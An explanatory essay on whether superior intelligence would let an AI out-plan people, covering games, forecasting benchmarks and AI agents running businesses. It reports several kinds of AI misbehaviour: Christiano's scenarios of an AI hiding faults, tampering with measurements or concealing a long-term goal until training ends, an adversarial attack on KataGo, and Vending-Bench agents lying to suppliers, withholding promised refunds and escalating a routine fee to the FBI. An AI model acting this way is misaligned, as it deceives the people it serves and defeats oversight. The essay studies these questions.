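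AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests treating markets as *anti-inductive*, because people look for patterns in prices and respond to them. Suppose a share costs £100 every Thursday and £102 every Friday, and each trade costs 50p a share. Traders who notice will buy on Thursdays and sell on Fridays, paying £1 a share in trading costs. If the Friday price stays the same, their purchases will push the Thursday price up to £101, when the remaining rise only covers the cost of trading. By then, only those who found the pattern early will have profited from it.

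Real patterns tend to shrink without disappearing. In a 2016 paper, the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 characteristics that academics had reported as predicting share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26 per cent lower outside the original research period, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Some of the 26 per cent fall probably occurred because the patterns were partly flukes, while the further fall suggests that investors read the research and traded on it.

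*Collective motion of predictive swarms* describes a computer model of agents competing for a resource. A few agents that looked ahead did better than a large number that simply moved towards more of the resource. When most agents looked ahead, those that looked further ahead got less of the resource, and the system became unstable. This is only a simple model, but it suggests that looking ahead may help a planner much less when its rivals do it too.

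### Commitment, fewer options and speed

A planner can sometimes make an opponent predictable by committing to an action first. Suppose two courier firms are each deciding whether to enter a district. A firm that enters alone earns £100 a day, but if both enter, each loses £50. If one firm signs a lease that it cannot cancel, its rival must choose between losing £50 and staying out, so it will probably stay out. The first firm doesn't need to know how its rival would otherwise have reasoned. Commitment fails if the rival doesn't see it, doesn't care about the loss or has already signed a lease of its own.

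Restricting an opponent's options can also replace prediction. Suppose Holmes could get off at any of ten equally good stations, and all that mattered was whether Moriarty caught him. Moriarty would catch Holmes 10 per cent of the time if he could watch one station, and 90 per cent of the time if he had accomplices at nine. If he also closed the tenth, he would be certain to catch Holmes. Moriarty would be no better at predicting Holmes in any of these cases.

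Speed helps when it lets an agent see the opponent's move before choosing its own, as the rock-paper-scissors robot does. With the original two stations, Moriarty would always catch Holmes if someone at Canterbury could signal, before Moriarty's train had to stop, whether Holmes had got off there. Even if the signal were wrong one time in five and Holmes knew about the signal, Moriarty could average a payoff of about 73 instead of 40.

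### Evidence from games with hidden information

Strong players can have a substantial advantage in games with hidden information even when their opponents randomise, because finding the right probabilities in a complicated game is itself a skill. For example, the poker program Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in 2017, and their program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Libratus aimed mainly for a strategy that was hard to exploit, rather than one based on its opponents' habits.

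The methods behind these programs needed more computation as hidden information grew. A Texas hold'em poker player can have any of 1,326 hands, while in the board game Stratego each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It uses the game so far to estimate what the hidden pieces are likely to be, tests moves against samples of those possibilities, and then chooses a move.

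Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, and paid him extra for each win or draw. He could therefore look for weaknesses between games, but he didn't find one that let him win regularly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

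*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play on an ordinary computer at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent in a game where two players command armies on a grid, see only the squares near their own, and move simultaneously every half second. The agent learned by playing against itself for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and topped the public rankings for ten consecutive weeks.

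The best humans still won about a quarter of the games in one match and a third in the other. Some of the agent's advantage may come from reacting faster, because a person can do little planning in half a second. Stratego is better evidence of skill at choosing moves, because its players take turns.

A long winning record doesn't rule out a weakness that a determined opponent could find. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games by getting KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones, although it played so badly otherwise that amateurs could beat it. Human players then learned the attack and used it. In 2024, researchers reported that retraining could protect Go programs against the known attack, but that newly trained attackers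 still beat every defence tested.

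## Whether greater intelligence pays over long horizons

A game of Go or Stratego lasts a few hours at most, and a program can play millions of practice games before it plays a champion. People who run companies or countries may wait years to learn whether a strategy worked, and they get few attempts. Superhuman play in games therefore does not show how much extra intelligence would help with plans that take years.

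In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that greater intelligence would help much less with long-term tasks than with short ones. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, design and parts of science within a few decades, but doubted that an AI could take over the world by out-planning everyone.

### The case for diminishing returns

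Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Engineers can test a bridge design against heavy loads before anyone builds it. A company's ten-year strategy is different, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. The argument runs as follows:

1. Beyond some horizon, sophisticated forecasts are no better than simple rules.
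2. Superior information processing therefore gives AI its main advantage in short-term tasks.
3. People will also have AI tools for short-term tasks.
4. An AI that makes long-term plans would have to compete with people who use those tools.
5. It would therefore probably not have an overwhelming advantage.

They illustrate the first step with a curve showing how much skill a forecaster needs to predict as well as possible at each horizon. The curve rises at first, because events further ahead take more data and reasoning to predict. It then falls, because the best available forecast becomes a rule of thumb that anyone can apply. (They use "chaotic" loosely, for any system that is very sensitive to its starting state.)

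The value of skill follows the same pattern in the digit-shifting process, which moves a number's digits one place to the left at each step. One forecaster has measured the starting number to six decimal places and another to nine, and both have to name the first digit after each step. Both are always right for the first five steps. The better measurement helps only for the next three, when the second forecaster is still always right and the first has to guess. From the ninth step on, both are guessing and are right one time in ten.

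A thought experiment applies this to two companies. In the first, an AI adviser suggests decisions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains them in terms people can check. Human managers make the final choice. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen after calculating a huge number of possible later moves. The board would have to trust the AI blindly, possibly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in a world much less predictable than chess, and doubt that a sensible board would agree to this.

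They mention that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since programs improved sharply in the late 2010s, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Chess counts as a short-term task in their sense, so this doesn't contradict their argument, but it shows that a partnership can lose its advantage as the machine improves.

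### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), in which Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched Swedish men's jobs in 2011 with their results in tests for military service, usually taken at 18. The tests gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. A score of 5 covers the middle 20 per cent of those tested, and 9 the top 4 per cent. Psychologists also interviewed men who scored at least 5 and rated their potential as leaders on a similar scale.

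| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
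| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |

Doctors and lawyers, whose decisions usually have a shorter horizon, outscore politicians and chief executives on the cognitive test. The chief executives of the largest firms earn three times as much as doctors, but they score only about 0.85 standard deviations above the population average (one standard deviation is 1.9 points). Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, who score about three standard deviations above average.

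That doesn't follow if leaders also need other qualities. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on sixteen unrelated traits, including intelligence, and that companies hire the top 0.1 per cent of people by their total. Those people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.4/√16, or about 0.85, on each trait. This matches the Swedish figure, even though in this example greater intelligence would make every one of them a better chief executive.

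The figure of sixteen equal traits is invented, but Dal Bó and colleagues partly support the general explanation. They describe academics as clever people who lack leadership, and the chief executives of large firms have the highest leadership scores in the table. Intelligence and leadership scores correlate at only 0.34, so choosing people for one often means accepting less of the other.

Cognitive scores also rise with responsibility, from 5.8 to 6.7 as firms get larger and from 5.9 for local councillors to 6.4 for members of parliament. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-term, so on their account we might expect the scores to fall. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found in a 2018 study of more than a million Swedish men that the chief executives of large companies had about the same cognitive ability as doctors.

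The Swedish scores are therefore weak evidence of diminishing returns and no evidence about minds far outside the human range. If each standard deviation of intelligence kept adding the same amount, someone average in the other fifteen traits would need to be about 13.5 standard deviations above average in intelligence to match those chief executives. An AI might be that intelligent, though no person is. The two sides disagree about whether each standard deviation would still add the same amount that far out.

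### Growth that does not settle down

Kosoy replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory, which mainly describes systems that stay within bounds, whereas wealth and technology have no limit that will matter soon. They have grown for centuries without settling into a fixed pattern, so a better long-term planner could still gain a lot.

Barak answered that simple rules predict such trends about as well as complicated ones, and that the rest is noise. This may be true of forecasting a trend, but a planner can also try to change it. Suppose one firm grows by 8 per cent in a typical year and another by 5 per cent, each with random variation of about 10 percentage points. Nobody can predict either firm's growth next year with any precision, and the first firm has only a 58 per cent chance of growing more than the second. If both start at the same size, the first has a 74 per cent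 chance of being larger after ten years and a 92 per cent chance after fifty.

This example shows that the advantage of skill can become clearer over time even as detailed forecasts become worthless. The result depends on the better firm continuing to grow faster than its rivals, which may not happen if they copy its methods.

Kosoy also doubted that people could easily hand the short-term parts of a conflict to AI tools, because they would have to specify each goal. To defend against a cyberattack, for instance, someone has to define what counts as preventing a break-in. Barak thought hacking was a poor example, since experts already catalogue security flaws and can check whether an attack works. Kosoy replied that a full specification would take colossal effort for many real systems and could still miss an attack on the hardware.

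### Harm without superior long-term planning

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted several of Barak and Edelman's points but argued that AI systems could cause serious harm without planning better than people over long periods. If a company rewarded an AI for code that appears to work, the AI could learn to hide faults or tamper with the company's measurements, using only its short-term skills. Penalising each trick the company discovered might teach the AI to be honest, or it might teach the AI to avoid tricks that people would eventually notice. The second lesson would require the AI to care about a longer period than the original task did.

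In Christiano's other route, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. It would then have a reason to perform well until training ended, so good performance would not reveal the goal. Christiano guessed that there was a 40 per cent chance of significant problems from the first route and a 25 per cent chance of serious ones from the second.

Edelman replied that businesses have strong reasons to deal with tampering that harms them, and that hidden goals would have to arise extremely consistently to undermine the essay's argument. Another reader pointed out that an AI with an advantage only in short-term tasks could choose a short plan, such as breaking into many computers.

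These replies are compatible with the curve. They are objections to how much safety it provides, since a planner doesn't need to foresee the next ten years if it can gain a decisive advantage in a week.

### Whether people are near the limit

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, agreed that Barak and Edelman had identified a real effect but objected to the falling part of their curve. When detailed prediction fails, finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them still takes skill, so intelligence still helps, although each increase brings less benefit. Heninger concluded that the gap between a superintelligent AI and people with narrower AI tools may be smaller than one would expect, but that the argument does not show it is close to zero.

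The digit-shifting example fits Barak and Edelman's version because it has a trivial long-run rule, under which each digit comes up a tenth of the time. Most real quantities have no obvious rule like this. An insurer estimating how often a town will flood over the next thirty years cannot predict individual storms, but it still has to judge which records to trust, how the climate and the drains are changing, and which other towns are comparable.

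In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala makes the related point that limits to prediction do not imply that people are near them. One blogger adds that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. If chaos made it impossible to plan well, humans could not have built cities or eradicated smallpox. To rule out a much better planner, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, using an argument that does not also rule out further human progress.

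Sotala's review of research on expertise suggests another reason why people do badly at long-range judgement. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau classed weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and test pilots among the good performers, and stockbrokers, intelligence analysts, parole officers and clinical psychologists among the bad. The good performers tend to face similar tasks repeatedly and find out quickly whether they were right. In some of the other fields, experienced people are hardly better than novices because they get little feedback.

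Long-range planners also get little feedback, so their poor record could come from a lack of practice as well as from unpredictable events. If lack of practice is the main cause, there could be a lot of room to improve. An AI would also have to wait to learn from its own long-term plans, but it could study the outcomes of far more past decisions than any person could.

### How human accuracy falls with time

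The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying political forecasts in the 1980s, after noticing that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He later collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, nearing chance at about five years.

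Tetlock later helped to run a team in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies, in which most questions closed within a year. The most accurate participants, who became known as *superforecasters*, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the limit at 100 days, because people with the same public information did better even at 300 days.

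The book advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that fall between "clocklike" ones, which a rule of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which no one can answer. Barak and Edelman cite this as support for their curve. But how far the middle range extends depends on the subject. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published the results of forecasts about slow-changing things, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

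The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides some evidence on horizons of about three years. In 2022, the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

Subject experts and superforecasters were equally accurate, which could mean that both had reached the limit of what can be predicted, but they clearly missed something about AI. Both groups gave AI less than a one-in-ten chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems achieved it that July. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but the experts gave a higher chance than the superforecasters did, which suggests that better knowledge of the field helped.

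### AI against the best human forecasters

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They thought chance limits how accurate such forecasts can be, and that people are already close to that limit. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the prediction a great test case because it would be revealing if AI stopped improving at about the level of the best human forecasters.

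Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems since 2024. Both answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question, where zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative number means that the professionals won:

| Period | AI team's score |
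|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. The professionals still did better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Adding weaker AI systems made the AI team much worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

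The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, was also close. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that an AI was leading the summer tournament on 20 August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

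A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions are about how published figures such as share prices will change, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

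Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with superforecasters' past performance. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare their results with the AI systems'. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

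It is also unclear how much the leading systems add to market prices. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current market price, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of them improved on it. By August, 442 entrants had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the large number tested. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest.

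By late 2026, AI had matched the best human forecasters without clearly passing them, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Alexander (2026) goes slightly further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. AI systems had closed a large gap in about a year, but the change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show whether they were still improving.

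### Small differences in accuracy

Forecasting scores can make a useful advantage look trivial. Take a series of events that each have a 70 per cent chance of happening. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 70 per cent has an average error of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

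A forecaster who always says 60 per cent has an average error of 0.22. Knowing the exact probabilities would lower that error by less than 5 per cent, because most of it comes from chance. It would take more than 300 such questions to reliably distinguish this difference from luck, and a season of the Metaculus Cup has about fifty.

The difference could still be worth a lot. If a market offers a contract for 60p that pays £1 if the event happens, the better forecaster can expect to make 10p on each, a return of 17 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that chance accounts for most of the remaining error, but an AI with slightly better probabilities could do much better than people at any task where it can use its forecasts repeatedly.

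### Long-range forecasts that nobody can score yet

None of these comparisons reveals much about long horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have been settled, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The AI systems are too new to have a record on five- or ten-year forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten tested a longer-range forecast by asking two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7 per cent and the other 8.8 per cent, while a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10 per cent. The close agreement suggests that the AI systems reason much as a skilled person does, but it cannot show that any of the forecasts is right. If all three forecasters relied on the same evidence and habits of thought, they could all be wrong in the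 same way.

Barak and Edelman are most interested in how an AI working alone compares with people who use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, cites an experiment in which 991 people became 24 to 28 per cent more accurate when they had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an early language model. The review also mentions that professional forecasters already use language models. The professionals who held a narrow lead in summer 2026 may therefore have been closer to people using AI than to unaided people. If so, their lead gives Barak and Edelman's essay some support, though only on short-term questions.

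### Training for long tasks

Completing a long task and forecasting distant events are different abilities, and an excellent forecaster may be hopeless at running a firm. A courier firm may forecast next year's demand no better than its rivals and still outgrow them because it loses fewer parcels and corrects mistakes sooner.

Barak and Edelman also argued that long tasks would be hard to learn. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. If the only reward comes at the end, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the AI reaches the reward in 37 per cent of attempts at a 100-step task but in only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task. Useful feedback therefore becomes exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

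In one experiment in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman trained an AI to label images of handwritten digits and varied how far back the training method went when crediting earlier answers for a reward. Lengthening this horizon increased the compute needed for training roughly in proportion, but it hardly changed how quickly results improved with larger models and more training.

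The two findings are compatible. The digit task had no dead ends, so it measured only the difficulty of working out which action earned a reward. A trainer can also avoid much of the exponential problem by rewarding progress along the way, as a driving instructor does by commenting on each turn. This works when someone can recognise progress, which is much harder with a company strategy that loses money for eight years and may pay off in the ninth.

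### AI agents in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated business called *Vending-Bench* in 2025. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings over many simulated months. Each of these jobs is easy, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can keep doing them.

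Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first tests, finishing with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders or assumed goods had arrived before they had, and some never recovered. One decided the $2 daily fee was a financial crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The failures did not cluster around the point where an agent's memory filled up, so running out of memory does not seem to explain them.

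Customers' daily purchases varied at random, but running the vending machine well did not require predicting each one. The agents failed at things that were easy to foresee or check. They performed poorly because they lost track of the situation and failed to recover, long before limits on how far ahead they could predict would have mattered.

A harder version covers a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. In late 2025, the best model finished with about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, partly by lying to suppliers and promising customers refunds it did not pay. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than either model made. Much stronger models had appeared by late 2026, so these scores are most useful as a record of how quickly agents were improving.

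Anthropic and Andon Labs also let an AI run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first trial, in spring 2025, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It lost money over about a month. A later trial with newer models mostly made a profit.

For the later trial, the researchers gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which set targets and reviewed its decisions. They concluded that the chief executive helped little. Making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped much more. This small trial is consistent with Barak and Edelman's view that AI is more useful for well-defined work than for strategy. However, similar models filled both roles, and a tiny shop offers few strategic choices.

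A capable AI chief executive could make thousands of ordinary decisions about prices, hiring and stock slightly better than its rivals, and change course sooner when a decision goes wrong. The gains would accumulate as they did for the faster-growing firm, so the AI might not need a strategy that nobody else can understand. Barak and Edelman would answer that a human chief executive could delegate the same decisions to AI tools.

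The difference between the two companies would then depend on what the human still does. A human who approves every decision slows the company down, and Barak and Edelman's own example of chess suggests that the human's changes may eventually make the results worse. If the human approves only the broad goals, the company loses little speed, but the AI does most of the planning. One reader of the essay asked how easily a "human with AI advisor" could turn into an "AI with a human peripheral".
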